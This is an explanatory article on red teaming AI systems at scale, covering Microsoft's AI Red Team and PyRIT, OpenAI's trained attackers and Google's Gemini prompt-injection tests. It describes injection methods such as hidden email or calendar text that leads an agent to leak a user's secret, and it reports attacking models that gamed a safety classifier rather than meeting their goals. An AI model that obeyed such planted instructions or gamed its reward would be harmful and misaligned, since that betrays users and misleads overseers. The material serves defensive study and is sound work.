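# Red Teaming AI Systems at Scale, and the Use of AI Agents for Internal Offensive Security

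## What red teaming means for AI systems and why developers tried to scale it

Red teaming means attacking an organisation's own products or networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. It began in the US military, which ran Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Computer security later adopted it. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an enterprise, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The defenders, who detect and stop attacks, are called the blue team. Under NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team typically defends the enterprise over a significant period,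 in realistic operating conditions and according to set rules. Offensive security is the broader term for the part of a security programme that tests defences by attacking them.

AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" for tests of their own models and products. At first, people carried out the attacks. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used automated red teaming, in which software, usually a language model, writes and runs the attacks. They did so partly because of the way language models fail and partly because manual exercises take so much skilled labour.

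A security flaw in conventional software is usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of the AI red team that Microsoft founded in 2018, contrasts such flaws with harmful output from generative models. A generative model's output is partly random, so the model can refuse a request on one run and comply with the same request on the next. A tester who gets one bad answer knows that the failure can happen, but not much about how often it will, why it did, or which other wordings would cause it. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) compares attacks on AI to social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into breaking the rules.

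AI systems can also fail in more ways than conventional software. A conventional red team looks for ways to steal data or passwords, or to take control of a machine. A language model can have these weaknesses too, but it can also write hate speech or explain how to commit a crime. Some of these failures follow a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse, but others happen without an attacker. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users, including people in distress, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who never tried to provoke it.

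Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) caution in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that red teaming findings describe a model at one moment and may no longer hold after an update. Even an improvement can create a need for retesting. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

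### Two activities under one name

In one kind of AI red teaming, the target is an AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent (a language model that works towards a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line). The attacker tries to make the system produce something harmful or act against its user. For agents, the main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material the model reads to divert it from its user's task. The injection is indirect when it arrives through a web page, file or email. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an email with hidden text instructing an agent to forward its user's internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, sends the messages outside the company. The same email sent to a thousand inboxes threatens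 every agent that summarises them.

In the other kind of red teaming, an AI agent tries to break into the company's own systems or a copy of them, or searches the company's source code for flaws. Success is mostly judged as in conventional security, by whether the agent reached the data. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that Google is putting effort into AI attackers partly because real attackers already use AI and may have taken the data by the time an alarm reaches the defenders.

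An attacker that acts on real systems can damage them, so Google's red team works under strict rules of engagement. It may attack only what Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. It may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone, or touch real customer data. It keeps a detailed log so the blue team can tell an exercise from a real intrusion and later check what they missed.

The two activities overlap in practice. Google's conventional red team sometimes breaks into an internal system so that its AI specialists can attack from there. Fabian and Rosenblatt also report that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can take actions.

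### The parts of an exercise

Both activities need a target, a threat model, an attacker, a grader, a fix and a retest. People can do all of this, but there are never enough of them, and the shortage differs at each step.

Red teamers have to choose which version of a model to test. Testing a snapshot from before safety training gives early warning of what the model can do, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that the results may be obsolete by release. Testing the finished product gives an accurate picture, but only after the public has it. The same model can also be safe in one harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of work) and vulnerable in another, so each combination of version and harness is a separate target. At Microsoft, fully manual testing became impractical because the number of products grew and each had a wider range of things to test.

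A threat model is a statement of what the attacker controls and wants, and what counts as success. Microsoft's testers start from possible real-world harms and work backwards to how an attacker might cause them. Automation has helped least with this part of red teaming, which takes knowledge of the product and of actual attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely heavily on automated tools but still have people set priorities and define new categories of harm.

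Writing the attacks is easier to delegate. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early red teaming with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They found that models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew larger, so a human tester would have to work longer for each success. The work can also harm testers, who have to think like adversaries and spend their days with disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues list psychological harm among the risks.

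The idea of giving this job to a language model goes back at least to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers argued that hand-written tests were too expensive to produce in large numbers or wide variety. They had one model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. When they trained the attacking model to provoke such replies, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the same word. The researchers presented the method as a complement to human testers, partly because a biased attacker or classifier would miss whole classes of failure.

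The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Models do this well enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but Microsoft found that it needed specialists for medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. Graders also need more expertise as models become more capable, as Ahmad and colleagues note, so fewer people are qualified even as the need for them grows. According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts for its alignment assessment, and its experts reviewed hundreds.

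Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have to deal with them, so finding flaws faster can simply lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. A fix for a language model is also unlikely to be final. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. Training makes this harder but not impossible, so the realistic aim is to make attacks take more effort. Fixes can also introduce new risks, which is one reason Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair.

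An easy way to retest each new version of a model is to run a fixed set of tests built from what people found earlier, as OpenAI does with some of its outside testers' findings. But a model can do well against known attacks and remain open to new ones, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets give a false sense of security. Human teams can't produce new attacks for every version of every product, which is probably the best argument for automating the attacker.

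### Counting successes

Red teaming exercises usually report an attack success rate, which commonly means either the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario is a test situation in which the attacker has a set goal. The same test can have a very low success rate per attempt and a high one per scenario.

The arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

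1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% in 10 independent attempts, just over 50% in 69, about 63% in 100, and more than 99% in 500.

Any success rate should therefore be reported with its n, and published comparisons often get this wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study in which a new jailbreak scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method was allowed 392 responses per request, while the established one was allowed only one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They also sent requests without any jailbreak to an older Meta model, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on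 the same model, though with a different grader.

But real attempts are not independent. The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* that strong prompt injections against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula would give about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred.

The main reason is that p differs between scenarios. Suppose an attempt succeeds 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has succeeded in about 43% of them, compared with 63% if p were 1% in every scenario. A scenario in which 50 attempts have failed is probably one of the hard ones, so the 51st attempt is less likely than average to succeed.

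Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which came after the one for Opus 5, shows the effect. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. The last column below applies the formula to the per-attempt rate.

| Model (with extended thinking, without added prompt-injection safeguards) | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Scenarios the formula predicts |
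|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the four models, and attacks on it succeeded about thirty times as often per attempt as attacks on Sonnet 5. Yet it did better than Opus 5 on a separate benchmark of fixed attacks that also covers tasks other than coding, with attack success rates of 1.0% and 4.8% respectively within 15 attempts. So the order of the models depends on the test. The July card had also reported different figures for Opus 5 with extended thinking, with attacks succeeding in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 scenarios. The later card corrects an error in earlier runs, but that error concerns runs without extended thinking, so it does not by itself explain the change.

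In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for the variation in p. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which no attack has succeeded after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than the simple formula implies. The exponent α is small when attacks almost never succeed on many of the requests. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that single-attempt tests can rank attacks wrongly. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one method trailed another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

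Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from each failure, which raises the true figure, or if the defender notices repeated attempts and cuts them off, which lowers it. Anthropic calls its own test deliberately permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 tries at each. Outside attackers usually do not know the system they face, and each additional try raises the chance of detection.

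Grader errors also distort the measured success rate. If a is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it counts as successes, the measured rate is on average s·a + f·(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. One system scores 60% because the grader counts more failures as successes than it misses real successes, and the other scores 46% because the grader does the reverse. At the low rates that developers now report, false positives matter most. If the true rate is 0.5% and the grader catches every real success but counts 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 2.5%, and about four out of five reported successes are false.

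## Microsoft's AI Red Team and its tests of more than 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, though SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams* traces the company's work in this area back more than two decades. At first, the team looked for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool the machine-learning models of the time, such as altering an input so that a classifier would mislabel it. In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool that automated attacks on such models.

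Generative models introduced failures outside conventional security, such as biased or inaccurate answers. Microsoft calls these "responsible AI harms". When it released the team's automation software, Microsoft (2024) explained that testers of generative systems have to look for these harms and for security failures at the same time. The same technique can cause both. For example, a tester who has found a way to plant a prompt injection can try to make an assistant leak a file or write abuse.

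The team therefore brought together security specialists, responsible-AI experts and researchers who study attacks on machine-learning models. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that its operations in 2021 dealt mainly with application security, and that the share looking for responsible-AI harms has grown since. According to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a podcast interview with two team members, the team now also tests whether models could help someone build chemical or biological weapons, and how they behave when they act autonomously. Tori Westerhoff, one of the two members interviewed, leads the operations and has a background in neuroscience and national security.

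### What the 80 operations covered

Bullwinkel and colleagues' January 2025 paper draws on 80 operations that covered more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the breakdown: 45% were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins (add-ons that connect an assistant to another service) and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). About three quarters of the tests therefore dealt with products built around a model rather than a model on its own.

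Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 100 operations in 2025 alone, about one and a half times as many as in 2024. That would put the 2024 total at roughly 67, so more than half of the operations behind the paper probably took place in the last year it covers. Its lessons are therefore based largely on the products of 2024, before agents became common.

Even at the higher pace, the team tests only a small part of what Microsoft releases. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The team's 100 or so operations a year can't cover most of them, even though one operation can cover several products and the two figures come from different periods. The red team concentrates on new and high-impact technology, and product teams run their own assessments.

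Bullwinkel and colleagues also give the number of operations but don't report how many weaknesses they found, how serious these were, how many the product teams fixed or how many hours the work took. They chose the five case studies themselves, presumably because the cases were instructive. No team can list the weaknesses it missed. Reports from outsiders would reveal some of them, but Microsoft does not say how many of the more than 11,000 submissions its Security Response Center handled in 2025 concerned AI products that its red team had already tested.

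There is a standard way to estimate what testers miss, which ecologists use to count animals and software engineers have borrowed to count bugs. Two teams test the same product without consulting each other. If one finds a weaknesses, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

a × b / m

Suppose the teams find 20 and 15 weaknesses, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30, and the teams have found 25 of them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, but both teams will find the obvious ones. In the year before its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. It may therefore have the data for such a comparison, but it has not published one.

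### Describing an attack in five parts

A stolen password and a cruel reply are hard to compare, so the team records all its findings in one format, which it calls a threat model ontology. The format has five parts:

- The system is the model or application under test.
- The actor is the person whom the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack at three levels of detail. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as gaining access. A technique is a method of completing that stage, and a procedure is the sequence of steps that reproduces the result.
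- The weakness is the flaw that made the attack or failure possible.
- The impact is the harm that follows, such as stolen data or dangerous advice.

The team takes its tactics and techniques, where it can, from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS covers AI systems.

In one case study, the team tested an application that used generative AI to process video. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, common video software, that had a well-known type of flaw called server-side request forgery. This type of flaw lets outsiders make a server send requests they could not send directly, and here it could have given an attacker higher privileges in the system. The table below compares this case with another from the paper, in which testers posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

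| Part | Video application | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that processes video with generative AI | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | A hostile user | A user with depressive thoughts or thoughts of self-harm |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Examine the service from outside, then exploit a part of it that is open to the public | Hold long conversations in which the user expresses distress |
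| Weakness | An outdated component with a known type of flaw | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | Higher privileges inside the system | Possible damage to the user's mental health |

The flaw in the video application was unrelated to its AI model, so a tester who only sent prompts to the model would have missed it. The chatbot case had no attacker, and a format designed only for break-ins could not describe it. That is a good reason to treat the actor and the impact as separate parts.

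However, the ontology does not record how often a failure occurs. This hardly matters for conventional flaws like the one in the video application, which work more or less every time. But a chatbot might mishandle one conversation in three or one in three thousand, and the two findings would look the same in this format. Someone deciding which to fix first would also need to know how often each failure occurs.

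### Lessons that bear on scale

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the operations. Four are mainly about what to look for, and the other four have more to do with whether red teaming can be done at a larger scale. On what to look for, they advise testers to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model poses different risks in a creative-writing tool and in one that summarises patients' records. They warn that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. They find that responsible-AI harms are pervasive but difficult to measure, and they expect that securing AI systems will never be complete.

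The team found that simple attacks often work. For example, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused harmful requests in text, but its image input was far less well protected. Much academic research on attacking models instead uses gradients, which are calculated from a model's internal values and show which change to an input would most push the output in a chosen direction. Calculating them takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which outsiders rarely have.

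This finding makes red teaming at scale easier, since crude attacks are easy to produce in bulk and are also what most real attackers will try. But it describes products tested up to 2024, and some newer models are harder targets, as Claude Sonnet 5 was for Gray Swan's trained attacker. Also, a red team that stops once a crude attack works won't learn what a more patient attacker could do.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a score, which makes models easy to compare but covers only harms that have already been defined. Red teamers can look for new kinds of harm. In another case study, the team examined whether a recent language model could persuade people to take risks, and combined it with speech software to test whether the system could run a scam from start to finish. No existing benchmark would have tested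 this. However, red teaming takes much more human effort, and its results are hard to compare. If testers look for different things in each product, a product with more findings is not necessarily less safe.

The lesson on automation is that it can cover more of the possible risks. Software can try many more attacks than people can, and can repeat each one to estimate how often it causes a failure. The best evidence comes from a test of one of Microsoft's copilots. The team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies within hours, which Microsoft says would otherwise have taken weeks.

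That is a large gain in speed, but it doesn't establish a gain in coverage. Microsoft did not report how many of the prompts succeeded, how much they differed, or whether they exposed anything a person would have missed. All of them belonged to one category of harm, which a person had chosen. They may have been repetitive, like those of the attacking model that Perez and colleagues trained, so several thousand prompts could contain far fewer distinct ideas. A better test would give human and automated testers the same product for the same number of hours and compare the weaknesses each found.

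The remaining lesson is that people are still crucial to red teaming. Besides the need for specialist graders, Microsoft gave two reasons in a January 2025 post about the paper. Harm means different things in different cultures, while language models learn mostly from English text. Testers also need emotional intelligence to judge, for instance, how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

The argument from expertise is the most likely to weaken with time, because models know far more about specialist subjects than they did in 2024. But a model that knows a subject may still grade poorly, and Microsoft's own researchers have since found that common ways of using models as graders can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. The argument from culture looks more durable, because a team that doesn't know what counts as a dangerous rumour or a slur in some region can't set up its software to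 look for it.

### What PyRIT automates

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) began in 2022 as a collection of single-purpose scripts, after the team found that Counterfit did not suit generative systems. Microsoft released it as open source in February 2024. PyRIT attacks AI systems while they run, whereas Microsoft uses other agents to search its own source code for flaws.

To start a test with PyRIT, a person chooses the target and the harm to look for, and supplies a first set of prompts. A language model can then write more prompts like them. Components called converters change the form of a prompt, for example by translating it, to check whether a safeguard depends on particular wording. PyRIT sends the prompts to the target and passes each reply to a scorer, which may be a conventional classifier, a content filter or another language model. A single-turn attack ends there. In a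 multi-turn attack, PyRIT uses the score to compose its next message and continues until it reaches the goal or a set limit. It stores every exchange so that people can examine them later.

Multi-turn attacks take longer but are closer to how a determined person behaves. They depend more on the scorer, because PyRIT uses its result to choose what to try next. If the scorer labels a refusal as a success, PyRIT may stop too early, and if it misses a partial success, PyRIT may abandon a promising approach.

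Microsoft describes PyRIT as an aid to manual red teaming, not a replacement for it. The software shows where risks might be, and a specialist then investigates. People also control the strategy. This division of labour saves the most time on harms the team already understands and can describe in a prompt.

PyRIT has grown considerably since 2024. In April 2026, *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026) reported that it had more than 53 sets of adversarial prompts, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies. Version 1.0.0 followed on July 24, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, which also reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to September 30. By December the current version was 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* package page lists three ways to use it: a scanner for repeatable tests, a Python framework for building custom ones, and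 a graphical interface called CoPyRIT for running attacks by hand.

The scanner moves PyRIT closer to benchmarking. Microsoft now offers standard scenarios that cover hundreds of test objectives, including harmful content, psychological risks and data leaks. A company that runs the same scenarios on every version of a product gets comparable results but gives up some of the open-ended search that Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the point of red teaming.

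Microsoft sells the same technology to its customers. The AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, uses PyRIT's attack strategies. In November 2025, Microsoft extended the tool's testing from models to agents (Microsoft, 2025).

PyRIT has been weak at testing agents. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published an outside assessment, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. It found that PyRIT has good support for long adversarial conversations, scoring and record-keeping. But PyRIT does not itself run agents or track their memory, permissions or tool use. A tester can tell a model in a prompt that it has an administrator's permissions and see what it writes. This shows how the model responds to the claim, but not whether the real system would have blocked the action. The assessment used GPT-4, by then an old model,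 as a target and was finished before PyRIT 1.0.0 came out, so some details may be out of date.

Microsoft addressed part of this gap in May 2026 with RAMPART, a testing framework built on PyRIT. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*, security researchers use PyRIT to look for unknown weaknesses in a finished system, while engineers use RAMPART during development. An engineer writes a test for a particular danger, such as a poisoned email meant to misdirect an agent. RAMPART runs the scenario and checks what the agent did, including which tools it used. Once the red team has found a weakness, engineers can turn it into a test that runs after every change to the product, so the red team doesn't have to spend time retesting.

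Because agents don't behave the same way every time, RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a threshold to the results. Microsoft's example requires an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. That would be a weak standard for a serious attack. An agent that only just meets it fails one time in five, so an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once.

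The number of runs matters as well. An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would have a 38% chance of passing a test that required eight safe runs out of ten, but only about a 2% chance if the test required 80 out of 100.

### The External Red Team Alliance

Software can repeat tests the team knows how to run, but it can't easily supply knowledge the team lacks. On July 27, 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) to bring in some of that knowledge from outside. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that many of the most serious failures of AI systems take specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge to find, and that no internal team can have all of it. For example, it may take a doctor to recognize harmful advice, or someone who knows the local politics to recognize a threat.

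EXTRA has two parts. Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, some of which study how attackers could manipulate or abuse AI systems, and others how AI could help defenders. It is also assembling a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who will take part in red teaming. Only the network addresses the shortage of testers. The gifts to the labs are unrestricted, which protects the labs' independence but also means they don't have to test any Microsoft product.

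One member is the Alignment Research Group at New York University, which studies the longer-term risks of highly capable AI systems. It received $25,000 for its existing research (NYU, 2026). That is a modest sum for a group led by three professors and is unlikely to pay for sustained testing of Microsoft's products.

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes the network of specialists as still being built. The company has not reported any weaknesses that EXTRA's members have found, and it has not said whether they will be able to test products before release or publish their findings.

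## Automated prompt-injection attackers at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI's early red-teaming exercises were mostly manual, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). In early 2022 it asked outside experts to test DALL·E 2, an image-generation model, and it has brought in outsiders for its major models since.

Ahmad and colleagues give examples of what the testers found. GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice in spoken conversations, and some indirect descriptions got past DALL·E's safeguards against sexual images. OpenAI also matched the testing to the product, prioritizing natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for DALL·E 3.

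Outsiders can make an assessment more credible, because they have less reason than employees to play down a problem. But OpenAI decides whom to invite and sets the first priorities. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers with research or business interests may gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early.

This kind of testing is expensive, so OpenAI used models to extend what testers found. Testers of DALL·E 3 had found gaps in its handling of misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these subjects, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many similar prompts and then check whether the system refused each one or rewrote it adequately. People still had to discover each kind of failure before GPT-4 could write more prompts to test for it.

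*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model to find attacks. OpenAI published it in November 2024, together with Ahmad and colleagues' paper on outside testers.

### Why variety and success conflict

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. An attacker trained this way tends to repeat an attack that works, because repeating it earns the full reward while a new attack might fail. This is why Perez and colleagues' trained attacker became repetitive. A model prompted for attacks without this training produces more variety, but hardly any of its attacks work.

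Developers need attacks that are both varied and successful, because failed attacks reveal no weaknesses. If the successful ones are all versions of one attack, they reveal a single weakness, and a model trained on them may learn to resist only that attack.

Beutel and colleagues split the job in two. First, a language model wrote a long list of goals for the attacker, each with its own test of success. For example, advice on stealing a car and advice on laundering money became separate goals. Then the researchers trained a second model to reach these goals. It made several attempts at each one and earned more if an attempt differed from the earlier ones. They measured variety by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the lists:

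variety reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

In one version, they removed the part of each list that reflected the goal, so the attacker earned this reward only for changing its style or tactics.

They multiplied the rewards for success and variety instead of adding them. Suppose one attack always works but nearly copies the last one, so it scores 1 for success and 0.1 for variety, while another attack scores 0.5 on both. Adding the scores would rank the near-copy higher, at 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them ranks the more varied attack higher, at 0.25 to 0.1.

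The researchers tested the method on jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, using much smaller models as attackers. They made ten attempts per goal, and the success rates below are shares of all attempts. The variety score is 0 if all the attacks are identical.

| Attacker | Attempts that produced a reply flagged as unsafe | Variety | Attempts that met the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted but not trained to attack | 1% | 0.24 | not given |
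| Trained only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Trained with an earlier method of encouraging variety | 69% | 0.08 | 1% |
| Trained with a test for each goal | 89% | 0.11 | 15% |
| Also rewarded for variety over several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 3% |
| Also rewarded for variety in style only | 79% | 0.14 | 3% |

The new attackers were much more varied than the one trained only for success, and most of their attacks still worked. But the last column shows that the attacks mostly missed their assigned goals. Half of the attackers' reward for success came from a general classifier of unsafe content, and they learned to satisfy that classifier instead. An attacker assigned to make the model explain money laundering would usually have drawn an unsafe reply about something else.

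The variety score is also imperfect, because attacks from the earlier method scored fairly well on it but looked very similar to human readers. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with a spread of 42 percentage points around the earlier method's average success rate.

Beutel and colleagues also trained attackers to write indirect prompt injections, which they believed no automated method had done before. A general classifier cannot judge whether these attacks succeed, because a reply in another language is fine if the user asked for it but a failure if the instruction came from a web page. The reward for success therefore came entirely from a test specific to each goal, so the attackers could not earn it while ignoring their goals. They succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, depending on the version, compared with 2% for the untrained model, and their attacks were almost as varied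 as that model's. However, the goals were mostly harmless, such as making the model include a certain phrase or link.

### Google's attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has run on successive versions of its Gemini models since early 2024. The laboratory's researchers found the first successful injections by hand, but they couldn't keep up with new versions.

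In the simulated task, a user's conversation with Gemini contains a fictional secret, such as a passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarize the latest email or a calendar invitation, where the attacker has planted an instruction. The attack succeeds if Gemini uses its email or calendar tool to send the correct secret to the attacker. Software can check exactly whether this happened, so the grader is much harder to fool than a classifier of unsafe content.

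The attacker knows neither the secret nor the rest of the conversation. The researchers developed each attack on one set of conversations and tested it on new ones. Their attack success rate is the share of the new conversations in which the best single attack worked. Unlike a success rate per attempt or per scenario, it estimates how many users one malicious email could harm.

Google compared three kinds of automated attacker on Gemini. In the first, one model proposed attacks and another criticised them, guided by the probability that Gemini would do what the attacker wanted. The second, a search program, used the same probability but added random text, so its attacks made little sense to a human reader. The third tried several lines of attack in ordinary language, dropped the weak ones, and had access only to Gemini's replies. A fourth program turned successful attacks into thousands of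 variants, mainly for use in training.

Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of the three attackers succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every scenario. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop. These tests covered the model alone, without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

The researchers then tested eight defences, including filters for suspicious text and a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information. They first used attacks developed against the undefended model, then let the attackers adapt their attacks to each defence. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attacker and defence, the adapted attacks did at least as well as the original ones.

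In the other eight, practice made the attacks worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences made it hard to tell from Gemini's responses which changes were helping, so the attacker was misled even though the model was still vulnerable. An adaptive attacker's low success rate can therefore mean that the attacker failed to learn, so a careful test should include attacks developed elsewhere.

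### What adversarial training changed

Google next used the attacks for adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on them. The researchers inserted successful attacks into a wide range of simulated conversations and paired each conversation with a reply in which the model ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also applied reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool, but they held back the calendar tool to test whether this resistance would carry over to it.

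The table compares the two models when the target secret was a passport number and the attackers could practise on the model under test.

| Tool | Attacker | Success rate, Gemini 2.0 | Success rate, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Proposer and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Random text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Email | Several lines of attack, replies only | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar | Proposer and critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
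| Calendar | Random text | 98.6% | 0% |
| Calendar | Several lines of attack, replies only | 100% | 94.6% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. But real attackers can choose their method, so the highest rate for each tool matters more. That rate fell by almost half for email but hardly at all for the calendar.

Before running these tests, Shi and colleagues had tried a large set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 on the new model, Gemini 2.5. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, although none of the tools involved had appeared in the training data. They point out that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. The training carried over to unfamiliar tools, but mainly against attacks developed for an older model.

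By one measure, the training did not make attacks harder to develop either. The best attacker needed 4,320 queries to develop its calendar attack on Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 on Gemini 2.5. These counts are rough because each attacker produced fewer than 20 attacks per scenario.

One likely reason is that Gemini 2.5 is more capable. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, since an injection is also an instruction. This would explain why random text stopped working while attacks in ordinary language often succeeded. The training does not seem to have made the model much less useful. It matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' votes, though that ranking could easily miss a small loss in usefulness.

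Adding a second layer of defence, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, helped far more. On the calendar task, the warning reduced the best attacker's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this case came from a few sentences in the prompt. But the warning suits this test unusually well. In a real product, a user may want the assistant to share private information, such as by sending a passport number to a travel agent.

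Shi and colleagues expect some of the defences, including the warning, to work less well against more complex attacks. In their tests, the attacker needed the model to take only one additional action, and the attacks were mostly text. The same kinds of attacker supplied the training data and the final test, so the results give little indication of how Gemini 2.5 would fare against other kinds of attacker.

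Google has since applied automated red teaming to the agent in its Chrome browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf. SecurityWeek reports that Google's systems generate malicious websites in an isolated environment and prioritise attacks that could arrive through advertisements or content posted by other users. These priorities are sensible because both routes let an attacker reach people on sites they have good reason to trust. Google calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to such browsers and uses several layers of defence against it.

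### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI launched the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025. Its agent mode can view pages, click and type inside a user's accounts, and it may read emails, shared documents and any website as it works. Security researchers soon showed that hidden text could manipulate the agent, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

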